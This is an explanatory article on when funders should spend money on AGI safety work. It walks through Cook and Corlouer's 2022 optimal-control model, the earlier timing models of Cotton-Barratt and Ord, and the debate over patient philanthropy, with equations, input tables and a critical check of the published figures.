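# When to spend money on AI safety: the 2022 model of Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer

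## The choice between spending and saving, and Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Some philanthropists think its arrival could end in catastrophe, so they fund technical research on safe systems and attempts to influence the companies and governments that will control AI development. These funders have to decide when to spend their money as well as what to spend it on. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022) treated the timing as a mathematical optimisation problem. In the version of their post that the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, they tentatively conclude that funders collectively should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%.

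A funder who saves money earns a return on it and can buy more work later. At 7% a year, the money doubles in about ten years. But work on making AGI safe is useless if AGI has already arrived, and nobody knows when that will be. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, describes the problem for a single donor, whose savings stop mattering after the singularity (the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition). The donor would like to give the same amount every year until then, but can't calculate that amount without knowing how many years are left.

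A funder can assign probabilities to the years in which AGI might arrive, and this probability distribution is called AGI timelines. A funder whose timelines put even odds on AGI by 2030 has much less reason to save and earn compound interest than one whose timelines put even odds on 2050. Returns also diminish, so each further dollar or hour of work adds less than the one before, because the best projects get money first and a hundred times as many researchers don't finish a hundred times as fast. This is a reason to spread spending over many years, whatever the timelines. The choice also depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later success counts for less. Here the rate reflects risk rather than impatience, since a later success is a little less likely to be worth anything if a war or a pandemic may ruin the whole plan before AGI comes.

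### The case for waiting

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has made the best-known case for "patient philanthropy", which means investing now to give much more later, perhaps centuries later. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…*, he starts from the US stock market, which has returned over 7% a year for a century. Another century at that rate would multiply a fund about a thousandfold, and any reason for spending today has to outweigh that growth. Later donors will also know more. A donor two hundred years ago could not have paid for anti-malarial bed nets or known why they were useful. And if the future is long, now is unlikely to be the time when money can do the most good.

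Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, argues that in the long run the cost of doing good can't rise as fast as invested money grows, because market interest rates include compensation for investors' impatience. Suppose the market returns 7% a year and ordinary investors discount their own future welfare by 2% a year. If they are indifferent between consuming and investing at those rates, they must expect the dollar cost of a unit of welfare to rise by only 5% a year. A donor who lacks their impatience can invest at 7%, give a year later and do about 2% more good. Trammell later edited the post to clarify that this argument applies to donors who spend money at some date to raise welfare at that date, and not to research funding. Much of AI safety spending is research funding, for which only his simpler argument about returns and learning holds.

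Trammell makes an exception for AI. When Wiblin said that some people expect transformative AI within a decade or two, Trammell agreed that, if they are right, there is "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If it is more than about a decade away, he thought the choice between spending and saving was ambiguous. He also distinguished dangers that money can reduce, which make spending urgent, from those nobody can do anything about. An unavoidable 1% yearly chance of extinction only adds a percentage point to the discount rate, which changes the best timing slightly.

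Some people dispute that money loses its use when AGI arrives. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, the expected burst of very fast AI progress. By then investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and donors could hire AI researchers without the usual difficulty of finding people. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that the other future donors hold AI shares too, so a billion dollars that makes up half of this year's giving might grow to ten billion and still be a small share of a trillion-dollar total. MacAskill's draft figure for how much of its budget a large donor should spend before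 the end of 2029 was 5%, while Carol N's is 30–50%. Both expect AGI soon, and their figures differ mostly because they disagree about what money will be able to do once it arrives.

### Ord on which work to do first

An earlier version of the question concerns labour. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when an hour of work does the most to prevent human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. His main reason for delay is nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that AI was not the most critical risk, that self-improvement was not the critical part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

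Some kinds of work are worth more early, though. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction helps most before much work has been done. Ord calls this course setting. Skills and better organisation help in all the years that remain. Work that recruits other workers compounds, and an early hour of it "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. The consideration he is least sure of is serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. He advised spending the next decade on direction, capacity and growth, and leaving most of the research on particular risks to the decades after that. Based on a survey of experts, he expected most of the AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away.

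The next day a reader commented that the argument had left something out. Suppose AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20. Then a researcher who starts now would contribute a far larger share of the safety research done before AI arrives if it arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50.

### Why unknown difficulty gives a logarithm

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt quantifies that idea. He considers two scenarios. "AI soon" means that roughly human-level AGI comes within 20 years, so by 2035, and "AI later" means that it comes in 20 to 70 years. He leaves out later dates because he thought current work would matter less for them. Work for the soon case assumes that AGI is close and tries to solve part of the problem directly. In the comments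 on the online announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he suggested studying the most likely designs for AGI, methods of containing it, and data sets of human values, though he said all of these might prove useless.

To compare the two cases he needs to know how fast returns diminish, and here he relies on an earlier post of his, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Assume that a problem has a threshold D: nothing works until D units of resources have gone in, and then the problem is solved. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. A simple way to write down that ignorance is to spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. The chance that z units are enough is then

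P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and every doubling of z adds the same amount to it. If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 10,000, there are about ten doublings between them, each worth about ten percentage points. The derivative gives the value of one more unit:

P′(z) = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

In the same example, one more researcher-year on top of 100 adds about 0.14 of a percentage point, and on top of 1,000 about 0.014. Marginal value is inversely proportional to the total work. That total includes all the work anyone will have done by the deadline, because an extra hour today changes the outcome only if the final total would otherwise have fallen just short.

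Cotton-Barratt notes that an even spread over orders of magnitude can't be right everywhere, since probabilities have to add up to one, but he offers it as a fair description of the middle of the range. It fails where people know something definite about the task. If the task includes 1,000 units of routine labour, the first 999 achieve nothing, and if a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point. A different starting assumption, the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, also gives a marginal value with 1/z in it, so that factor does not depend on the spread being exactly even.

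### The two ratios

Write S for the problem of making AI safe if it comes soon and L for the same problem if it comes later. The value of a little extra work on either is the probability of facing it, p, times the chance that the extra work solves it. By the argument above, that chance is proportional to n/r. Here r is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline, and n measures how well aimed today's work is, which is Ord's nearsightedness as a number. Dividing one value by the other gives the direct-work model:

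v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The simple version omits a further factor, which accounts for how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span, because this factor can't be large. Even if the difficulty of one problem might span six orders of magnitude and that of the other three, the factor would be only 2.

This model takes for granted that work today has no effect on how much others do later, which Cotton-Barratt calls "particularly questionable". His growth model goes to the opposite extreme. Let h be all the work done on a problem so far, and let that total grow exponentially, driven by the work itself, until the deadline. One extra unit now raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and the total stays higher by the same fraction ever after. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, a given percentage increase is worth the same whether the deadline falls in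 10 years or in 60. The length of time cancels out, and so does all the future work:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

For the inputs, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute. They had discussed the probabilities beforehand; the other estimates came without discussion.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI soon against AI later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
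| n(S)/n(L) | How well aimed today's work is | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work before the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done up to 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at AI soon is worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at AI later, even though AI later is between four and five times as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work aimed at AI later is worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work aimed at AI soon.

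Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that work aimed at AI arriving later is valuable mainly because it attracts more work. He also took the models as weak evidence that people should give more attention to the possibility of AI arriving soon. His less mathematical reason for this was that people avoid looking foolish, and someone who spends twenty years preparing for a scenario they give a 1% chance will look foolish afterwards 99 times in 100.

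### How much the numbers can bear

The estimates are few and vary widely. Replacing the median of 10 for total work with the lowest answer, 1.4, lowers the direct-work result from 3.3 to 0.46, which reverses the conclusion. Replacing the median of 3 for past work with either of the two higher answers makes the growth model favour AI soon. Cotton-Barratt warned that exchanging one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

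The result depends mostly on the probabilities of the two cases. With the other medians held fixed, the direct-work model favours AI soon if it is more than one fifteenth as likely as AI later, while the growth model requires it to be more than one third as likely. The institute's median for this relative probability, 0.22, lies between the two thresholds, so the models give opposite results. For someone who thinks the two cases equally likely, the ratio in favour of AI soon is 15 in the direct-work model and 3 in the growth model. Since both models then favour AI soon, that person doesn't need to decide how much work today leads to more work later.

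The assumption of logarithmic returns matters nearly as much. In the last paragraph of his appendix, Cotton-Barratt writes that it "was doing quite a bit of work", and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions. A short calculation supports this. If the chance of success rose with the square root of resources instead, marginal value would fall as 1 over the square root of the total. The factor of 10 for total work would then shrink to about 3.2, and the direct-work result would be almost exactly 1, which would remove the preference for AI soon without changing any of the estimates.

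Researchers still disagree about the comparison. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from January 2026, lists two advantages of longer timelines that Ord would recognise: more time for resources to grow before the critical period, and more time to understand the problem. But it says that efforts against an AI takeover have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, and that direct work has more leverage towards the shorter end of that range.

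### From two periods to a yearly schedule

Three of Cotton-Barratt's ideas reappear in the 2022 model. First, the date of AGI is uncertain, and the value of work is an average over the possible dates. Second, returns diminish, though Cook and Corlouer use different formulas. Third, only people working now will get the chance to act on early risks. Cook and Corlouer likewise observe that the opportunity to bet on short timelines exists only now.

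The 2015 report, however, doesn't model money. It compares two uses of an hour at a single moment, so a funder can't use it to decide how much of an endowment to keep for next year. That decision needs a model in which capital earns interest and the answer is a spending schedule, the amount to spend in each year from now on. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey worked out how to draw down a stock of capital over time so as to get the most from it. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies his model to donors. Michael Dickens put AGI timelines into a calculation of this sort before Cook and Corlouer did, in his 2021 *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*. He used one spending decision per decade because yearly decisions gave his software too many variables to handle.

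Cook and Corlouer's literature review cites Trammell and several others on patient philanthropy, but not Cotton-Barratt's report or Ord's 2014 article. Their model has ideas in common with both, but nothing on record shows that they borrowed from either.

Corlouer began the project in summer 2021 on a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), where Lennart Stern was his mentor. He spent that summer at CEEALAR, a residence in England for people working on projects in effective altruism, a movement and circle of donors that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, then funded him to continue part-time with Tristan Cook. They designed the model together, and Cook wrote the code and ran the computations. They published the post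 on 24 October 2022 with a notebook in which funders could replace Cook and Corlouer's guesses with their own.

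## How the model turns money into a chance of success

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has set aside for AI risk. Each year this funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research is the stock of technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe systems that past spending has built up. Influence is also a stock, the funder's degree of control over the development of AGI through personal connections or policy. Cook and Corlouer measure both in rough units of useful effort, in which an expert's hour counts for more than a novice's and work that has become irrelevant counts for nothing. The funder wants both stocks to be large when AGI arrives.

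### Money, research and influence

Let M be the funder's capital in millions of dollars, x the yearly spending on research and y the yearly spending on influence. A prime marks a yearly rate of change. Capital follows

M′ = r × M − x − y

where r is the rate at which unspent money grows. The stock of research, R, follows

R′ = x^η × R^α + λ × R

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly returns to spending diminish. Cook's default for research is 0.3, so doubling research spending multiplies the yearly growth of research by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Spending $100m a year adds about 4 units of research a year, and spending $200m adds about 4.9.

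The exponent α (alpha) sets whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. It is positive in a field where earlier work opens up questions that many people can pursue at once, and negative where newcomers must study longer and longer before they can contribute. Cook couldn't tell which effect was stronger and chose 0, which removes the factor. λ (lambda) is the rate at which the stock of research changes without any spending. Cook sets it to −0.03, so research loses about 3% of its value a year and half of it in 23 years.

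Influence, I, has its own values of η, α and λ and one extra factor:

I′ = c × y^η × I^α + λ × I

Here η is 0.2, so doubling the spending adds only 15% to the growth of influence. Cook sets α to 0.3 because a funder with a good reputation finds it easier to win more trust. He sets λ to −0.25, which halves influence in 2.8 years, because the AI companies a funder has access to may lose ground and new ones keep appearing. The factor c represents competition. Each dollar buys less influence as more groups try to sway AI developers and more organisations become able to build AGI. Cook sets c at 1 for 2015, 0.9 for 2017 and 0.6 for 2022, and has it eventually fall to 0.02, when influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015. The funder therefore has a reason to buy influence late, because it decays, but the rising price is a reason to buy early.

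### From the two stocks to a probability

The two stocks combine into a single number, preparedness, written S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function and use it for goods that can partly replace each other. The weight γ (gamma), 0.6 by default, sets the importance of research relative to influence. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, preparedness is their weighted sum. If ρ is a large negative number, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever stock is scarcer. Cook chose 0.3, which makes a balanced mix more effective but doesn't make either stock essential. For example, 15 units of each give a preparedness of 15, while 30 units of research with no influence give about 5.5.

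He made this choice because he thought making AGI safe is mainly a technical problem but can't be done in practice without influencing AI developers. That reason doesn't quite fit the choice, since for any ρ above zero, enough research alone can reach any level of preparedness. Someone who thinks influence is strictly necessary should pick zero or a negative value.

The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given preparedness is an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

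Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance of success is 50%, and l sets the steepness of the curve. Users can decide what counts as success, such as avoiding an existential catastrophe or preventing suffering on a vast scale. They set the curve with two inputs: the chance of success if AGI came this year, for which Cook uses 10%, and l, for which he uses 0.15. Going from 10% to 50% then takes about 15 more units of preparedness. One more unit adds about 1.4 percentage points when the chance is 10%, about 3.8 when it is 50%, and steadily less after that.

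On the lower half of this curve, each unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by more than the one before, unlike in Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model. Spending within a single year still has diminishing returns, because of η. But a funder far down the curve may have a reason to save for a larger round of spending that reaches the steep part.

The quantity the funder tries to maximise is

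U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

For every possible arrival date t, the model multiplies the chance of success at that date by p(t), the probability that AGI arrives then, and discounts the result at rate d. It then adds up the results for all dates. The user gives two points on the AGI timeline, for instance 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the program fits a log-normal curve through them. That curve starts at zero, so it puts very little probability on the next year or two, whatever the user believes about them. In discussing a second model that uses the same curve, Cook and Corlouer say that more weight on those years would inevitably raise initial spending.

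Some people think AGI might go well or badly whatever funders do. They don't need to change the model's equations, because the cases where funding makes no difference add the same amount to every spending schedule's score. They only need to enter the chance of success in the cases where funding matters.

### One million dollars

The program uses past spending to work out how much research and influence existed in 2022. Cook estimates $198m spent on research since 2005, growing at 25% a year, and $167m on influence since 2015, growing at 40% a year. With these inputs, the equations above give about 26 units of research, 7 units of influence and a preparedness of about 17. These three results are a rough calculation and do not appear in the post.

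Suppose the funder is spending $100m a year on research and adds another $1m. The extra $1m produces about 0.012 units of research, which add about 0.005 to preparedness. If AGI arrived straight afterwards, the chance of success would be about 0.007 percentage points higher. The same $1m would produce five times as much research if it were added to a budget of $10m a year.

The funder could invest the million instead. On Cook's growth path, it would grow to nearly $4m in ten years. Spending it then would add almost four times as much research as spending $1m now, if the yearly budget were still about $100m. If AGI came in year nine, the money would still be unspent and would add nothing.

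### The fire alarm

That last point holds unless the user adds a fire alarm to the model, a moment shortly before AGI arrives when the funder learns for certain how much time is left and can spend a fraction f of the remaining capital at a steady rate until then. Preparedness then includes the research and influence that this spending produces, so savings have some value even when AGI comes early.

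Cook guesses that the warning would last half a year, based on how far a less careful company might be behind a leading company that had built AGI and was holding it back for safety reasons. He sets f at 10% because the funder might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell assets and make grants in time. He also expects money to do less by then. Only a few researchers, perhaps all inside the company, might have the access needed for useful work, so he lowers the exponent for research to 0.05, which means doubling the money adds just 3.5%. He lowers the exponent for influence to 0.1. The main results use f = 0, so a fault in this part of the model doesn't affect them.

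### Where the inputs come from

The program has around 40 inputs that a user can set. The default values are Cook's, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook wrote of these values, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." For most, he also gives a range that he was 90% confident contained the right value.

| Input | Default | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $4,000m | $1,000m to $15,000m |
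| Growth of capital in 2022 | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Eventual growth of capital | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| η for research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| η for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| α for research | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| α for influence | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| λ for research | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| λ for influence | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

The starting capital comes from the fortunes of a few people. In October 2022, *Forbes* put the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, at $8,200m, and that of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, at $17,000m. Cook added $7,100m for everyone else and assumed that roughly 15% of this combined wealth was for AGI risk, which he gave as at least $4,000m. More than half of the combined wealth was Bankman-Fried's, and FTX collapsed the month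 after the post appeared. Cook and Corlouer support the 15%, which is also a judgement, by citing $157m in AI grants out of the roughly $1,500m Open Philanthropy had spent. That is 10%, but elsewhere in the same appendix they put its AI grants at $243.5m, which would be 16%.

Cook noted that the movement's funds had grown from $10,000m in 2015 to $32,300m in mid-2022. He put this at 21% a year, though over seven years it is closer to 18%. He expected the rate to fall to about 10% within ten years and eventually to 8.5%, the historical return of the US stock market. A rate of about 20% is hard to accept as a return on saving, because it includes money from new donors, most of whom would presumably have arrived whether or not earlier donors saved. The equation for capital makes all growth proportional to what the funder has kept, so the model overstates the benefit of waiting.

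The exponents are even rougher estimates. For influence, Cook noted that a person who builds up the safety community might cost $100,000 a year, while buying a stake in an AI company to sway its decisions might cost $100m a year. He took this wide spread as a sign that returns diminish steeply. An η of 0.15 would mean that the best 20% of spending produces about 80% of the results, as in the Pareto rule, and he settled on 0.2. For research, the exponent is 0.3, so the best 20% of spending produces about 60% of the results. He suggests using citations, or the votes that posts receive on a forum for alignment researchers, to get a better estimate.

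He based the decay rate of research on a guess that 1% to 30% of current work on large language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. That implies a loss of 3% to 12% a year, so his default rate is at the optimistic end of his guess.

At the default discount rate of 2% a year, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022. If the discount rate reflected only the risk of catastrophes other than AI, it would imply a 79% chance that one of them ruins the plan by 2100, which is pessimistic even by the standards of people who study such risks.

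### Finding the best schedule

A spending schedule needs two numbers for every moment up to 2100, so the program can't try them all. Cook and Corlouer turn to optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a path over time that makes a total as large as possible. The method gives each stock a changing price, called a costate, which is the amount that one more unit of that stock at time t would add to the final score U. Write the three prices as vM, vR and vI. They go into an expression called the Hamiltonian:

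H = Q × p × e^(−d × t) + vM × M′ + vR × R′ + vI × I′

It adds together the present moment's contribution to the score and the value of the current changes in the three stocks. The best schedule must meet three kinds of conditions.

At every moment, no small change in x or y can raise H. For research, with α at zero, this gives

vR × η × x^(η − 1) = vM

The left side is how much the last dollar spent on research adds to the score, and the right side is how much a saved dollar adds. If the left side were larger, the funder should spend more on research. The same equality holds for spending on influence.

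Each stock's price must also change over time at a rate equal to minus the derivative of H with respect to that stock. For money, without a fire alarm, this gives vM′ = −r × vM. The price of money falls at rate r because a dollar that arrives later misses the growth it would have earned by then.

At the end of the period, the money has run out and additional research and influence have no value, because nothing that happens later counts.

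The problem is hard to solve because some of these facts concern the start and others the end. The funder knows the three stocks in 2022 but not their prices. At the end, the funder knows the prices of research and influence but not their amounts. Mathematicians call this a boundary-value problem. Cook and Corlouer use SciPy's *solve_bvp*, a free numerical routine that starts with a guess at the whole path and adjusts it until the equations hold closely enough everywhere.

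The routine may settle on a schedule that isn't the best one. The conditions above hold for the best schedule, but they can also hold for one that only beats others very similar to it. With an S-shaped success curve, spending heavily now and saving for a later push might both be good plans while every compromise between them is worse. The routine's answer can then depend on the initial guess. SciPy's documentation shows the routine reaching two different solutions to an unrelated equation from two different guesses. Cook and Corlouer ran further optimisation to look for better schedules, but they acknowledge that they don't always find the best one. They add that most earlier uses of optimal control in effective altruism had equations with exact solutions that were guaranteed to be the best.

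The equations here differ in three places from those on the Center on Long-Term Risk's page. The success curve there lacks the inverse, leaving 1 + e^(…), which is always more than 1 and so can't be a probability. The conditions on the prices lack the minus sign. The influence equation subtracts λ × I although λ is already negative, so neglected influence would grow by 25% a year. These look like slips in the write-up, because in the same appendix Cook and Corlouer print the success curve correctly for a simplified version of the model and give influence a half-life, which makes sense only if influence decays.

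### A case simple enough to solve by hand

The full model has no formula for its answer, but a much simpler case does. This illustration is not in the post, although the values r = 10% and η = 0.3 come from Cook and Corlouer's stripped-down version. Suppose the funder spends only on research, capital always grows at r, and the value of one more unit of research, vR, falls at a constant rate h.

The value of a saved dollar falls at rate r. For the balance between spending and saving to hold at every moment, x^(1 − η) has to grow at r − h, so spending grows at

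(r − h) / (1 − η)

a year. The funder also has to use the whole endowment and no more, which fixes the starting level. The share of capital spent in the first year is r minus the growth rate of spending:

(h − η × r) / (1 − η)

Capital then grows or shrinks at the same rate as spending, so the share stays the same in every later year.

The rate h is mostly a matter of timelines. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success, then h is that yearly chance plus the discount rate. With Cook's 2% discount rate, the results are:

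| h | Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait for AGI | Yearly change in spending | Share of capital spent each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 23 years | +7% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 8% | 9 years | none | 10% |
| 20% | 18% | 4 years | −14% | 24% |

At h = 10%, the funder spends exactly what the investments earn. With longer timelines, the funder spends less and the endowment grows, and with shorter timelines, the funder spends more and the endowment shrinks.

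In this case, h affects the spending rate more than any other input does. Increasing h by one percentage point raises the spending rate by 1.4 points, while increasing investment growth by one point lowers it by 0.4. Increasing η from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the rate from 4.4% to 1.7% when h is 5%, but raises it from 21% to 27% when h is 20%. Both changes are much smaller than the difference in spending rate between a 23-year wait and a 4-year one.

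The formula stops working if capital grows fast enough. At a permanent 20% growth rate and h = 5%, the spending rate is negative, because the funder always gains by waiting another year. This doesn't happen in the full model, because growth slows and the period ends. In the full model, h is also not constant, since under log-normal timelines the yearly chance of AGI rises at first and later falls. The S-shaped curve also makes the value of more research depend on how much the funder already has.

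## What the model recommends, and how firmly

Cook and Corlouer ran the model on nine scenarios, one for each combination of three AGI timelines and three levels of difficulty, and kept all other inputs the same. In the short timeline, the chance of AGI is 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030. In the medium timeline, it is 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and in the long timeline, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2075. Difficulty sets the S-shaped curve that turns preparedness into a chance of success. The last three columns below follow from the formula for that curve.

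| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI came in 2022 | Steepness l | Extra units of preparedness needed to reach 50% | Value of one more unit in 2022 | Value of one more unit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 3.8 points | 5 points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 0.2 points | 1.25 points |

For each scenario they give the best spending rate, averaged over 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital:

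| Difficulty | Median AGI 2030 | Median AGI 2040 | Median AGI 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% or 6.5% |

The post is inconsistent about the two lowest figures. It gives the hard 2050 case as about 5% in one paragraph and about 6.5% in another, while a third passage gives 6% for hard 2040 and 9% for hard 2050. Those last two figures would mean spending faster when AGI is further away. They may have been swapped by accident, since reversing them makes them roughly agree with the others.

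These spending rates differ more in effect than they appear to, because the capital grows by an average of about 14% a year until 2030 on the default growth path. A funder who spends 5% a year has about twice as much money in 2030 as in 2022, while one who spends 35% a year has less than a fifth of the 2022 amount. In the medium and hard cases with AGI in 2040 or 2050, the model recommends spending more than funders were spending, but little enough that the fund still grows.

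In every scenario, research and influence each get roughly half the money this decade. Spending on influence falls faster after 2030, probably because competition makes influence much more expensive. Cook and Corlouer warn that other guesses about diminishing returns could easily change the split.

### Why difficulty works in both directions

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, from 25% up to 35%, but slower spending if AGI is likely by 2040 or 2050. The post doesn't fully explain this pattern, but the success curve suggests a reason.

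With short timelines, a funder in the easy case who spends 25% a year passes the 50% mark within about two years, by a rough calculation from the default inputs. After that, each further unit of preparedness is worth less, so it makes sense to save some money for the years after 2030, in case AGI is late. In the hard case with the same timelines, even 35% a year covers only about a quarter of the distance to the 50% mark by 2030. Each unit is still worth more than the one before, and little time is left to use savings.

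With long timelines, a funder facing a hard problem has decades to reach the level of preparedness where extra work helps most. One more unit of preparedness adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success in 2022, but could add six times as much once that chance is near 50%. Early work adds little in the early years, and some of it will have decayed by the time it would matter more, so the funder loses little by investing first. If the problem is easy, one more unit already adds 3.8 points in 2022, close to the most it will ever add, so early work helps immediately and in most of the years that follow.

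### What funders were actually spending

The claim that funders should spend more depends on an estimate of what they were spending in 2022. Cook and Corlouer estimate from four figures that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year.

The broadest estimate of the spending rate comes from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) counted about $420 million a year in donations against roughly $46 billion committed, or about 1%, but this covers all the causes that effective altruists support. For AI alone, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion in total. If at least a sixth of that total was meant for AI risk, it spent at most about 2.6% of its AI money that year. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaker, had given about $31 million to AI work in a little over a year. If at least a tenth of its $16.6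 billion was meant for AI, the rate was at most 1.9%. For funders trying to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, the post gives a rate of about 3% without a calculation.

The amounts spent are fairly reliable, but the sixth and the tenth are guesses, and the "at most" depends on them. If Open Philanthropy had intended only a tenth of its money for AI risk, its rate would have been 4.5%, close to the bottom of the recommended range. As a rough check, the two grantmakers' combined $111m is 2.8% of the model's starting capital of $4,000m, so the estimate is at least consistent with the model's other inputs.

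### How much better the best schedule is

To measure the cost of spending too slowly, Cook and Corlouer compared each best schedule with a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. They regard 4% as too high for spending in 2022 but perhaps too low for later years. The best schedule beats it by:

| Median AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
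| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These are relative gains in the model's score (the discounted chance of success), not percentage points. If a constant 4% gave a score of 0.20, a gain of 39.3% would raise it to about 0.28, and one of 1.55% to 0.203.

The percentages also leave out the cases in which funding makes no difference. If a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will go well whatever anyone does, the best schedule stays the same. But the 39.3% gain shrinks to less than 7% (ignoring discounting), because most of the total chance of success no longer depends on the funder.

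However, Cook and Corlouer call the gains lower bounds because better schedules than the ones they found may exist. They also scored the 4% rate over an unlimited period but their own schedules only up to 2100.

The smallest gain is in the hard 2050 case, which is also the source of the "at least 5%" in the post's headline advice. A funder who believes in that scenario and spends 4% is already doing almost as well as possible. The argument for a large change comes mostly from short timelines, and even there the highest recommended rate, 35%, improves on 4% by only 12.3%.

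Cook and Corlouer summarise this table differently in different versions of the post. On the Center on Long-Term Risk's page, they say the best schedule is in most cases 15% to 50% better than a projection of actual spending. On the forums, they say it is generally 5% to 35% better. The table is the same in both, and six of its nine entries are below 15%, so the forum range fits better. On the Center's page, they also give a gain of around 30% for the medium 2040 case, twice the figure in the table.

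A second comparison is with a funder who spends only what the investments earn, which keeps the capital constant. The gain over this strategy is 5% to 15% across all versions, and the 15% comes from the hard 2030 case. Since the gain over a constant 4% in that case is 12.3%, the constant 4% must do slightly better than spending the earnings. This is odd, because the earnings start at 20% a year, much closer to the recommended 35%. The unlimited period for the 4% rate may partly explain this.

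### Changing one input at a time

Cook and Corlouer then varied one input at a time. A 5% discount rate raises early spending, and a 0.5% rate lowers it.

In the model, slower growth of capital lowers the spending rate. Cook and Corlouer guessed that growth would fall from 20% to 8.5%, but they also tried a constant 5% and a fall from 10% to 5% over five years. In these slower runs, the funder still spends more than the 2022 rate and more than the capital earns. In the case solved by hand above, slower growth raised the spending rate instead. The S-shaped curve probably explains the difference, because a fund that grows faster will be richer over its lifetime, and a richer funder can aim for the steep part of the curve straight away.

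If returns to spending diminish less steeply, which a higher exponent represents, the funder should spend faster. The runs used exponents for research and influence at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times their defaults. This result may not hold for all timelines, because in the hand-solved case a higher exponent raised spending when AGI was likely to come soon but lowered it when AGI was likely to be far off.

If existing research makes new research cheaper (α = 0.5), the funder spends faster than at α = 0 to benefit sooner. The funder also spends faster than at zero if a few bottlenecks hold the field back (α = −0.5). Cook and Corlouer found this second result surprising and left it for later work. Their method sometimes settles on a schedule that isn't the best, so this unexplained result could be a numerical accident.

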